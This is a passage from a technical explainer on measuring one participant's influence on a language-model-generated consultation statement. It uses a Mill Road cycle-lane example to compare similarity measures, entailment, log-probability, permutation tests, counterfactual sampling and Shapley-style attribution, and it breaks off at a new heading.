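The organiser runs the system again without one participant. The new statement might be a paraphrase: "The council ought to put bike lanes along Mill Road. Local people with disabilities must not lose their places to park." It might be a reversal, identical to the original except that the council "should not build" the lanes. Or it might drop the word "Disabled" and so protect every resident's parking. A careful reader would say the paraphrase changes nothing of substance and the reversal changes the most.

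### Counting words

The simplest measure, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in both texts together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The same fraction works for any two sets, such as the sources that two statements cite. The original contains 15 different words and the paraphrase 20. They share six ("the", "council", "lanes", "Mill", "Road" and "their"), so there are 29 different words between them and the similarity is 6/29, or 0.21. The reversal keeps all 15 words and adds one, so its similarity to the original is 15/16, or 0.94.

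ROUGE is a family of measures designed for summaries. It calculates how much of a reference text $r$ reappears in another text $h$. *N*-grams are runs of $N$ consecutive words, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as, in slightly simpler notation,

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_h(g),\, \text{count}_r(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_r(g)},$$

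where $g$ runs over the different *N*-grams in the reference. With the original as the reference and $N=1$, the paraphrase scores 6/16. The reversal scores 16/16, which is perfect, because every word of the original is still there. With $N=2$, the reversal loses only the pair "should build".

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. These edits can be counted in letters or, as here, in words. The table shows each similarity subtracted from 1, so a larger number always means a larger change.

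| Distance from the original | Paraphrase | "Should not" | "Disabled" dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Edit distance in words | 15 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the paraphrase is furthest from the original. An organiser who used any of these measures would conclude that a participant who changed only the wording had much more influence than one who reversed the council's policy.

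Counts of shared words also agree only loosely with people's judgements. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) compared these counts with human ratings of how similar pairs of sentences are. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.47 with the ratings, and BLEU, a similar measure for translations, had 0.31. A neural network called RoBERTa-STS reached 0.92.

Counting words is still a good way to find texts with nearly the same wording. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) used edit distance to discard pairs of sentences that differed by more than about ten words. An organiser could use it to pick out the reruns with only a few changed words, then have somebody read those changes.

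### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings should handle paraphrases better, because texts with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers. The usual comparison is the cosine similarity. For lists $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots}{\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots}\,\sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2 + \dots}}.$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

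*BERTScore* (2019) introduced a version that matches each word to the most similar word in the other text, using embeddings that take the surrounding words into account, and averages the similarities. The paper's example is the sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" as closer to it than "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares more words with it.

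A made-up embedding with only two numbers shows why negation is still a problem. The first number is 5 for any text about cycle lanes, and the second is 1 for a text in favour and −1 for a text against. Two opposing texts then have the embeddings (5, 1) and (5, −1), and their cosine similarity is 24/26, or about 0.92. The second number records the disagreement, but the similarity is still high because the first number, which represents the shared topic, is much larger.

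Real embeddings behave similarly. With MPNet, a widely used model, Truong and colleagues found that "Global warming is real" had a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 to "There is no doubt that global warming is real". According to them, this happens because such models learn what a word means from the words around it, and people use opposite words in similar contexts.

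Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested how well eight embedding models distinguish a sentence from its negation. The average correlation between the models' cosine similarities and human ratings of similarity was 0.87. Cao then gave each model a sentence, a close paraphrase of it, and the same sentence with a simple negation. The paraphrase scored as more similar to the original than the negated sentence did in only 77 percent of cases, where guessing would give 50 percent.

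Both results can be true because the human ratings mostly concern topic. On the raters' scale, 0.2 means two texts differ but are about the same thing, and 0.6 means they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. The scale doesn't specifically address negation. A high correlation with these ratings is therefore only weak evidence that a measure can detect when a collective statement has reversed its position.

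Similarity scores also have no fixed meaning. Cao found that one family of models gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people considered almost unrelated. A report that two statements are "90 percent similar" is uninformative unless it also includes the same model's scores for pairs whose relationship is known.

Cosine similarity is probably worse at detecting negation in longer texts, since one "not" is a smaller part of the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one with the added words "very well". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one of the two was negated. Collective statements are often longer still, so the measure could easily miss a reversal in one sentence.

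Rewording a text can still affect its embedding. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) had language models paraphrase the texts in 19 English test sets. The average score of three embedding models fell from 70.5 to 66.5 or 68.1, depending on which language model wrote the paraphrases. Some of that drop may come from paraphrases that slightly changed the meaning.

A consultation needs embeddings that distinguish support from opposition. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three models on finding arguments for or against a claim. With the best of them, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7 percent of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Adding a second model that processes the request and each argument together, which usually improves searches, reduced this only to 38.5 percent.

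Further training on pairs of opposing arguments cut the error to 2 percent but made the model less sensitive to topic. On another set of arguments, the share of results that were on the requested side but about the wrong claim rose from 5.6 to 12.9 percent. Sparacino and colleagues could reduce this side effect in sufficiently powerful models by using more varied training examples. Truong and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Retraining MPNet lowered the similarity between "real" and "hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39, but the model's average score on document search fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

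Cao tried a method that needs less computation, giving more weight to the numbers in an embedding that best separate negated sentences from paraphrases. In the made-up example, multiplying the second number by three lowers the similarity of the opposing texts from 0.92 to 0.47. With the real models, reweighting raised the share of correct choices from 77 to 82 percent and lowered the correlation with human ratings by only about 0.01. The gain is worth that small loss, but the measure still scores the negated sentence as closer than the paraphrase 18 percent of the time, so it can't be the only basis for deciding a complaint.

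### Comparing claims

A person comparing two statements would probably go through them point by point. A program can imitate this by splitting each text into single assertions and checking whether the other text entails each one, meaning that the assertion must be true if the other text is. A natural language inference model can do the checking, since it estimates whether the first of two texts entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

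Each version of the Mill Road statement makes two claims, one about cycle lanes and one about parking. Let $E(A \to B)$ be the share of $B$'s claims that $A$ entails. A simple distance is then

$$D(A,B) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[E(A\to B) + E(B\to A)\big].$$

The original and the paraphrase entail each other's claims, so their distance is 0. The reversal has a distance of 0.5, because only the parking claim is entailed in each direction. Removing "Disabled" gives a distance of 0.25. The new statement still entails the original, because if all residents should keep their spaces, disabled residents should too, but the original doesn't entail the new statement. A program that checked only whether the new text entailed the old one would have missed the change.

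This is the only measure so far that puts the three versions in the right order. It also produces a list of changed claims, which a participant can read and dispute. Reporting contradicted claims separately from missing ones would improve it further, since a statement that opposes cycle lanes and one that never mentions them both fail to entail the original.

These distances assume that the inference model judges every entailment correctly. Cao cites research in which older language models still had trouble with negation after extra training on negated examples, so the inference model needs testing too. The distances also depend on how the program splits the text into claims. If it treats "on Mill Road" as a separate claim, the reversal changes a smaller share of the total.

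### Comparing probabilities

All of these measures need a second statement. An organiser who can see the probability that the language model assigns to each word can instead calculate how probable the published statement would have been without the participant's input. This avoids random variation between runs.

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use the average log-probability,

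$$\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\, x),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ are the words of the original output and $x$ is the altered input. A large fall after removing somebody's opinion means that the model would have been much less likely to write this exact statement.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, compare the probabilities of all the words the model might have written at each point, including those it didn't choose. If $P$ is the list of probabilities with the full input, $Q$ is the list with one sentence removed, and $M$ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

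$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}.$$

The divergence between two lists of next-word probabilities is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if no word is possible under both. For example, if the model's next word after "The council should" is either "not" or "build", and the probability of "not" is 0.1 with a cyclist's opinion in the input and 0.5 without it, the divergence at that point is about 0.15. Li and colleagues add up the divergences over the whole answer.

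They tested the method on question answering, using data in which earlier researchers had marked the sentence in the source text that supports each answer. The method found the marked sentence more often than the methods they compared it with, by an average of about 10.7 percent. In the hardest of the three test sets, the source texts averaged 94 sentences. A consultation is harder for the method, because many participants may support the same point and the model could have taken it from any of them.

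Probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning. If a participant's only effect was to make the model write "cycle lanes" instead of "bike lanes", the published wording becomes less probable without that participant, and this measure counts that as influence. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of two medical answers that recommend the same radiation therapy in a different word order. A model may assign these answers very different probabilities. The paper therefore bases its permutation test on cosine similarity, but this assumes that embeddings preserve meaning, which the results on negation call into question.

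### How much the choice of measure matters

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several of these measures on the same task. They altered parts of a news article or other source text, had a language model write its summary or answer again, and scored how much the output changed. Besides log-probability, they used cosine similarity, BERTScore, an entailment model applied to whole texts, and two measures based on the probability another model assigns to the original output given the new one. They then ranked the parts of the source by importance under each measure.

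Some rankings were very similar, such as those from cosine similarity and BERTScore. Others agreed less, such as those from BERTScore and one of the measures that use another model, which had a rank correlation of 0.75 for summaries and 0.83 for answers. The log-probability rankings differed clearly from the rest, but they performed best when the researchers judged them by the other measures. The researchers recommend log-probability when it is available. When it isn't, their results favour BERTScore as the closest substitute.

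In a survey of 88 people who work with language models, significantly more thought the BERTScore explanations showed how the model had produced its summary than thought the log-probability explanations did. This is weak evidence for BERTScore, because the participants couldn't see what the model had used and could judge only which explanation looked right.

Consultations often contain passages that say opposite things about the same proposal, which is rare in news articles. Measures that agree on news articles might therefore give different answers about whose opinion mattered in a dispute about cycle lanes.

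### Movement towards a participant's view

All of these distances are undirected. They measure how far apart two texts are, but not whether the statement moved towards a participant's view, so they can't distinguish a participant who got what they wanted from one whose contribution backfired, like the resident whose objection brought a street closure into the summary.

A directed measure brings in the participant's own opinion, $o_i$. With any similarity $s$, it is

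$$\Delta_i = s\big(o_i, f(N)\big) - s\big(o_i, f(N\setminus\{i\})\big),$$

which is positive if taking part moved the statement towards the participant's view. The gain $g_i$ for the library budget was the same idea applied to numbers.

The two kinds of measure are connected. If two towns are a kilometre apart, nobody can live more than a kilometre closer to one than to the other. In the same way, for any distance $d$ that obeys this rule (the triangle inequality),

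$$\big|d(o_i, f(N)) - d(o_i, f(N\setminus\{i\}))\big| \le d\big(f(N), f(N\setminus\{i\})\big).$$

If the text hardly changed, it can't have moved far towards anyone, so an undirected distance near zero can support the complaint "my view was ignored". A large distance is much less informative, because the statement may have moved towards the participant, away from them or neither. This rule holds for edit distance and Jaccard distance, but Rauba and colleagues note that it fails for cosine similarity. The rule also inherits the faults of the measure used. By edit distance, the one-word reversal brings the statement at most one word closer to an opponent of cycle lanes, although it gives that person everything they asked for.

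A participant who says that their view got too little weight needs a directed measure, which shows whether the statement moved towards that view or away from it. An organiser could build a readable one from claims by listing what the participant asked for and scoring each request 1 if the statement entails it, −1 if the statement contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. If the statement switches from supporting cycle lanes to opposing them, an opponent's score rises from −1 to 1. If the switch happened because the model took a cyclist's sarcastic comment literally, that cyclist's score falls from 1 to −1.

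The most direct choice for $s$ is the participant's own rating, but that requires them to read both statements. The Habermas Machine's reward model or DeliberationJudge could predict the ratings instead. A general-purpose chatbot is less promising. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, chatbots rated how well a summary reflected a person's opinion, and even the better chatbots' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.30 to 0.35 with people's own ratings.

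DeliberationJudge does better, but its tests used summaries that different models had written or that came from different sets of opinions. Two statements that differ by one participant's contribution may be much more alike, and those tests don't show whether adding a single "not" would change the judge's score. An organiser can check by having it score the original Mill Road statement, the paraphrase and the reversal against the opponent's opinion. The score should stay about the same for the paraphrase and rise for the reversal. If it doesn't, the judge is unsuitable for deciding whether that opponent's contribution helped them.

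## Separating a participant's effect from the model's random variation

The distance between two statements is hard to interpret without knowing how much the system's statements vary on the same input. Suppose a system mentions benches in 60 percent of the statements it generates from the same opinions. If it generates two statements from those opinions, there is a 48 percent chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) that only one of them mentions benches. If an organiser removes somebody who wrote only about parking and the new statement no longer mentions benches, chance could easily explain the difference. A single regeneration without a person therefore can't establish that person's influence.

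### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation is deliberate. Software that runs a language model has a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, which controls how often it picks less probable words. If $p(w)$ is a word's probability at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $\tau$ is

$$p_\tau(w) = \frac{p(w)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{w'} p(w')^{1/\tau}}.$$

If two words have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the more probable one rises to 69 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 55 percent at a temperature of 2. Every word affects the probabilities of the words after it, so one different word near the start can lead to a different paragraph.

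Choosing among drafts can increase or reduce this variation. In the Habermas Machine, one predicted ranking can determine which of two closely matched drafts wins, even when they differ in content. But if the reward model consistently scores one kind of draft higher, the winners will resemble one another more than the sixteen drafts do.

The order of the opinions adds variation if it changes from run to run, for instance because the software shuffles them. Ma found that summaries favour the first article. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that speakers later in a debate were mostly represented less accurately, though the decline flattened out. Telling the model to give all speakers equal attention did not detectably change this. Order can also favour later inputs, as in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026), where a model that merged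 other models' answers did better when the most accurate ones came last.

### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable word, so identical opinions should give identical statements. In practice they often don't, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it keeps three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition, so the same opinions can produce different statements depending on how many other people are using the service.

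A forum post also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* summarises the laboratory's test. The same prompt, run 1,000 times, produced 80 different texts with standard software but only one with software that always adds numbers in the same order.

Rounding can change which word a model picks when two words are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, describe a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 percent. They ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Across the twelve, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the standard deviation was zero.

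Such reversals are rare for any one word but common for whole texts. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's next-word choices when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. The choice changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, or 0.19 percent. If each of the roughly 170 steps in writing a 126-word statement independently had that chance of changing, about 28 percent of statements would change in at least one place. In a separate test on school mathematics problems, 53.8 percent of the answers changed.

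An organiser who runs the model on their own computers can largely avoid this variation by using 32-bit arithmetic or software designed to give repeatable results, such as that described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A single comparison then shows what removing the participant's paragraph did, but a trivial edit to the paragraph might have changed the statement just as much. If the organiser generated the published statement at a higher temperature, a test at temperature zero examines a different system from the one that produced it.

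### The permutation test

Rauba and colleagues instead accept the variation and measure it. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, tests whether changing the input changes the distribution of texts a system generates.

To measure a participant's effect, an organiser generates $k$ statements from everybody's contributions and $k$ more without that person's. A program measures the similarity of every pair of statements within the first set, which shows how much the system's output varies by itself. It also measures the similarity of every pair with one statement from each set. If the contribution makes no difference, the two lists of similarities should look much the same. The effect size $T$ measures how far they differ. Rauba and colleagues calculate it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, applied to cosine similarities instead of next-word probabilities.

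To find out whether chance could produce so large a $T$, the program shuffles the labels. It pools all $2k$ statements, picks $k$ at random to be the "with" set, treats the rest as the "without" set and calculates $T$ again. It repeats this $B$ times. If the contribution has no effect, the real labels are as arbitrary as the shuffled ones, so the real $T$ should not stand out. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } T \text{ at least as large as the real one}}{1+B}.$$

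A small p-value means that random labels seldom produce so large a difference. The shuffles cost very little because they reuse the same statements.

*Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) proposed an earlier version of the method, which shuffled the similarity scores instead of the statements. The 2025 version drops this because the scores are not independent. With five statements in each set, every statement in the full set appears in four of the ten scores within that set and five of the 25 scores across the sets, so one odd statement changes many scores at once.

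### An example with five participants

Suppose five people answer a consultation about a street. A and B want cycle lanes, C wants parking, D wants a lower speed limit and E wants benches. The organiser generates five statements from all the opinions, then five more for each person with that person's opinion left out, making 30 in total.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the distance between two statements be 0 if both or neither mention the removed person's request, and 1 if only one does. Let $T$ be the average distance between statements from different sets minus the average distance between statements from the same set.

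| Person removed | Request | Mentions with everyone | Mentions without this person | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cycle lanes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| B | Cycle lanes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 |
| C | Parking | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| D | Lower speed limit | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.17 |
| E | Benches | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.048 |

For E, 20 of the 25 pairs across the sets disagree about benches, so the average distance is 0.8. Only 4 of the 20 pairs within the sets disagree, an average of 0.2, so $T$ is 0.6. Ten statements are few enough to check every labelling instead of shuffling at random. There are 252 ways to divide them into a "with" set and a "without" set of five each. $T$ reaches 0.6 only if all four statements that mention benches fall in the same set, which happens in 12 of the 252 labellings. The p-value is therefore 12/252, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

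D's result is not significant, but D may well have had a large effect. Suppose the system's true rate of mentioning the speed limit is 60 percent with D's opinion and zero without it. Five statements per set would give a significant result only about 34 percent of the time. Ten per set would raise that to 83 percent.

### How well the test works

Rauba and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, not on collective statements. In one experiment, they added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a health question. They expected four medical roles to have little effect on the answers and four other roles to change them. With GPT-4, none of the medical roles significantly changed the answers, as expected, but only two of the other four did. With Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, three medical roles significantly changed the answers and none of the other roles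 did, the opposite of what they expected. The researchers conclude that smaller models are less robust, though the test may also be less reliable for them.

The results depended heavily on which embedding model measured the similarities. In one comparison, three of the eight roles had a significant effect with the usual embedding model, but all eight had one with each of three other models. Some of those effects were as small as 0.02, where 1 is the maximum. An organiser should therefore choose the measure before seeing any results, and report the effect size with the p-value.

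The results also depended on prompt length, with none of the eight roles having a significant effect when the prompt was 800 or 900 tokens long. Nine hundred tokens are roughly 700 words, or about ten opinions of the average length in the Habermas Machine's tests. A role may matter less in a long prompt, and the same could be true of one participant's opinion.

Another experiment by Rauba and colleagues suggests how to check the test before relying on it. They changed patient details that should not affect the medical advice, such as the name, and details that should, such as the cholesterol level, and counted how often the test reported a change in each case. In the same way, an organiser could correct a spelling mistake in one opinion and add a request for benches to another. If the spelling correction produces a significant result about as often as the request for benches, the test isn't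 ready to settle complaints. Rauba and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and ask for stronger evidence.

### Testing 500 people

With a threshold of 0.05, the test gives a false positive in up to 5 percent of cases where there is no effect. If an organiser tests 500 participants and none had any effect, about 25 will appear to have had one.

The simplest remedy, which Rauba and colleagues suggest, is the Bonferroni correction. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent. For the five people in the street example, the threshold becomes 0.01, and only C's result remains significant. For 500 people, it becomes 0.0001.

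With five statements per set, the p-value can never be that small. A symmetric measure like the $T$ in the example has the same value when the two sets are swapped, so at least two of the 252 labellings match the real result. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008.

| Statements per set | Possible labellings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 |
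| 9 | 48,620 | 0.00004 |

Each set therefore needs at least nine statements. If all nine statements with E's opinion mention benches and none of the nine without it does, the p-value is 2/48,620. If one of the nine with E's opinion leaves benches out, the p-value rises to 20/48,620, or 0.0004, and the result is no longer significant. An organiser who shuffles at random also needs at least 9,999 shuffles, because the smallest possible p-value with $B$ shuffles is $1/(1+B)$.

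Nine statements for each of 500 removals, plus nine from all the opinions, come to 4,509 statements. To detect effects reliably, the organiser would need more. Rauba and colleagues give an approximate rule for the number of samples,

$$k \propto \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/(2m)} + z_{1-\beta}}{\omega}\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of tests, $\alpha$ the overall threshold, $\beta$ the acceptable chance of missing a real effect, $\omega$ the size of that effect and $z_q$ the value below which a share $q$ of a standard normal distribution lies. For an 80 percent chance of detection, going from one test to 500 multiplies the required number by about 2.9. Halving the effect size multiplies it by four, which matters because one person's effect usually shrinks as the group grows.

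The Bonferroni correction makes an organiser less likely to tell someone that their contribution made a difference when it didn't, but more likely to miss a contribution that did. An organiser who wants to name the participants who influenced a statement should use the corrected threshold. If one person complains and the organiser tests only that complaint, no correction is needed, as long as the person did not choose the complaint after seeing a list of results.

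### When the test finds nothing

Rauba and colleagues say a non-significant result means only that the chosen similarity measure detected no shift in meaning. The contribution may still have had an influence that the test missed, perhaps because there were too few statements, as with D, or because the measure barely changes when a "not" is added.

To support the complaint "my view was ignored", an organiser has to show that any effect is too small to matter. Suppose none of five statements generated with E's opinion mentions benches. The true rate could still be as high as 45 percent, because at that rate all five statements would leave benches out about 5 percent of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). If none of 60 statements mentions benches, the same reasoning puts the rate below 5 percent. That would be good evidence that the system almost never passes on E's request, although E may still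 have affected the statement in other ways.

### The statement the organiser published

These tests describe a range of possible statements, but participants are affected by the one that the organiser published. Suppose the system mentions benches in 60 percent of the statements it generates with E's opinion and 20 percent of those it generates without it, and the published statement mentions them. E can reasonably ask whether that statement would have mentioned benches without E's opinion, but the two percentages are not enough to determine this.

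*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals. In an intervention, we change something and observe new outcomes, as we do when we regenerate a statement. A counterfactual is what an outcome that has already happened would have been if one thing had been different and everything else, including the model's random draws, had stayed the same.

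Keeping the luck the same requires a way to separate it from the model's probabilities. The Gumbel-max method does this by adding a random number to the logarithm of each word's probability and choosing the word with the highest total:

$$w^* = \arg\max_w \big[\log p(w) + u_w\big].$$

If the software draws the random numbers $u_w$ from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, it chooses each word with exactly its probability $p(w)$. It can save these numbers and reuse them after the organiser removes an opinion.

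Suppose the system must choose between "benches" and "trees" at one point in the statement. The probability of "benches" is 60 percent with E's opinion and 20 percent without it. The table shows the totals for two different pairs of random numbers.

| Random numbers for "benches" and "trees" | Totals with E's opinion | Totals without E's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.5 | −0.21 and −0.42: "benches" | −1.31 and 0.28: "trees" |
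| 2.0 and 0.1 | 1.49 and −0.82: "benches" | 0.39 and −0.12: "benches" |

With the random numbers in the top row, the statement mentions benches because of E, but with those in the bottom row, it would have mentioned them anyway. Of the random numbers that lead to "benches" with E's opinion, a third also do so without it.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a version of a language model that saves the state of the random number generator at every word, so that it can recreate the same numbers later. They report that this needs almost no extra computing resources. Reusing the same random seed is not enough, because the two inputs have different lengths.

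If nobody saved the random numbers, a method by Ravfogel and colleagues can estimate them from the finished text. It draws random numbers that would have produced the same words, then uses them to generate a new text. Repeating this gives a range of possible answers instead of one. In E's case, about a third of the new texts would contain "benches". The method needs the model's word probabilities, so an organiser who can see only a chatbot's replies can't use it.

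### What shared randomness assumes

The answer of one third depends on the Gumbel-max method, not just on the percentages. Suppose the software instead draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives each word a stretch of that range, starting with the most probable word. With E's opinion, "benches" comes first and occupies 0 to 0.6. Without it, "trees" occupies 0 to 0.8 and "benches" occupies 0.8 to 1. No number leads to "benches" both times, so a published mention of benches would always be due to E. If the software listed the words alphabetically, "benches" would occupy 0 to 0.6 with E's opinion and 0 to 0.2 without it, and the answer would again be one third. All three methods give the same percentages, so regenerating the statement any number of times could not show which one the software uses. Ravfogel and colleagues make this point in general terms.

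In this example, the Gumbel-max method attributes as little influence to E as the percentages allow. Chatzi and colleagues chose it because it tends to keep the original text. A word changes only if another word has become more probable relative to it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the probability of the word that actually appeared, here from 20 to 33 percent. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge other researchers' argument that a preference for stability needs its own justification in each application. In a dispute about influence, this preference favours an organiser who says the participant made no difference.

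An organiser can remove some of the doubt by generating the published statement with the Gumbel-max method and saving the random number generator's states. The counterfactual is then what that program would have written, and it no longer depends on a guess about how the program draws its words. However, the organiser still had to choose that program over others with the same probabilities.

The method also works better for the next few words than for a whole paragraph. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds treasure and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the rest with the same random numbers. The new story was identical for a while, but it ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. In a larger test with answers to 2,000 questions, they changed one word in each answer and regenerated the rest. The new endings were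 closer to the originals when they reused the saved random numbers than when they used new ones. Neither research group tested the method by removing a person's opinion from a group's input.

The comparison becomes less meaningful after the two statements first differ. Each saved number is tied to a position in the text, so the number for the fortieth word may be used in a different sentence in each version. The first difference is therefore more reliable evidence than the ones that follow.

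If the published statement had left out benches, the Gumbel-max method would show that it would also have left them out without E's opinion. E's request would then have made no difference to whether the published statement mentioned benches. But the system did not ignore E in general, because E's opinion tripled the chance of a mention.

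## Attribution with hundreds of participants

The test of whether E's request for benches made a difference involved five participants and at most a few dozen statements. In a consultation with 500 participants, there are far too many subsets of participants to generate a statement for each, and one person's effect may be too small to detect. Researchers have found good shortcuts for the first problem, but these don't make small effects easier to detect.

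### Too many subsets

Computing an exact Shapley value requires a statement generated from each subset of the participants. For $n$ participants, there are $2^n - 1$ subsets without the empty one, so five people require 31 statements, eight require 255 and ten require 1,023. For 500 people, the number of statements has 151 digits.

Permutation sampling is the oldest shortcut, and Mann and Shapley used it in 1960 to study the US Electoral College. One draws at random some of the orders in which the participants could arrive, instead of going through them all. One then generates a statement after each arrival and averages the change in score after each person's arrival across the sampled orders. With enough orders, the average comes as close to the true value as one likes.

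The number of random orders needed can be large. Suppose the system's output never varies in the example with 99 people who want cycle lanes and C, who wants parking. A hundred random orders require nearly 10,000 statements. A cyclist gets credit in an order only by arriving before the other 98, so after 100 orders about 36 cyclists would have an estimated value of zero. Others would have 0.01, 0.02 or more, although all 99 have the same true value. Participants who received a zero might well conclude that they had been ignored.

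A truncated version saves work by stopping each order once the score is close to its maximum and giving everyone who has not yet arrived zero for that order. In the cycling example, it could stop as soon as the statement mentions both themes, but it would then also give zero to a late arrival who would have crowded out somebody else's theme.

Kernel SHAP replaces the orders with a regression. One generates statements for a random selection of subsets and looks for the additive formula $b + \sum_{i \in S} a_i$ that best fits their scores. The fit gives each subset $S$ the weight

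$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}.$$

In a group of five, each subset of one or four people has a weight of 0.2, and each subset of two or three has a weight of 0.067. If one uses every subset and makes the formula match the scores for nobody and for everybody, each $a_i$ equals the Shapley value exactly. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies the method to documents that a model uses to answer a question, and suggests about ten subsets per document. At that rate, 500 participants would require about 5,000 statements. According to the paper, accuracy drops substantially with few subsets, and the method assumes independent documents, although documents on the same question often overlap. Participants' opinions on the same question surely overlap too.

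### Assuming that few contributions matter

One can manage with even fewer subsets if only a few contributions have any effect. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split a source text into sentences and repeatedly delete a random selection, with each sentence having a 50 percent chance of staying. After each deletion, they calculate how probable the model's original output still is. They then fit an additive formula to the log-odds of these probabilities, with a penalty on large weights:

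$$\min_{b,\,w}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(y_k - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ki}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Here $K$ is the number of random deletions, $y_k$ is the log-odds in run $k$, $v_{ki}$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed in and 0 if it didn't, and $w_i$ is that sentence's weight. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, pushes most weights to exactly zero. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text with 98 sentences. The method generates no new text, so sampling noise does not affect it, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

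Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that few sentences mattered for any one statement in their news summaries and answers, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) relies on the same pattern. Consultations often don't follow it. If 99 people ask for cycle lanes, a random half of the participants will almost always include some of them, so a sentence about cycle lanes stays probable and each of the 99 gets a weight close to zero. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method as an approximation of leave-one-out effects, but its results can differ from those effects when contributions overlap. In the three-person example, A and B each have a leave-one-out effect of 0. Fitting an additive formula to the theme count of every subset, with all subsets weighted equally and no penalty, gives each of them 1/2, their Banzhaf value.

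*MaxShapley* (2025) instead assumes that the score is a sum over separate points, each worth as much as the best source for it. This makes the calculation quick even for many sources. The theme count for the cyclists has this form, which is why one can work out their 1/99 by hand. But an organiser who relies on such a formula without rerunning the system is assuming that the system carries every theme somebody raises into the statement. The participant whose request for benches never appeared disputes that assumption.

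### A test on product reviews

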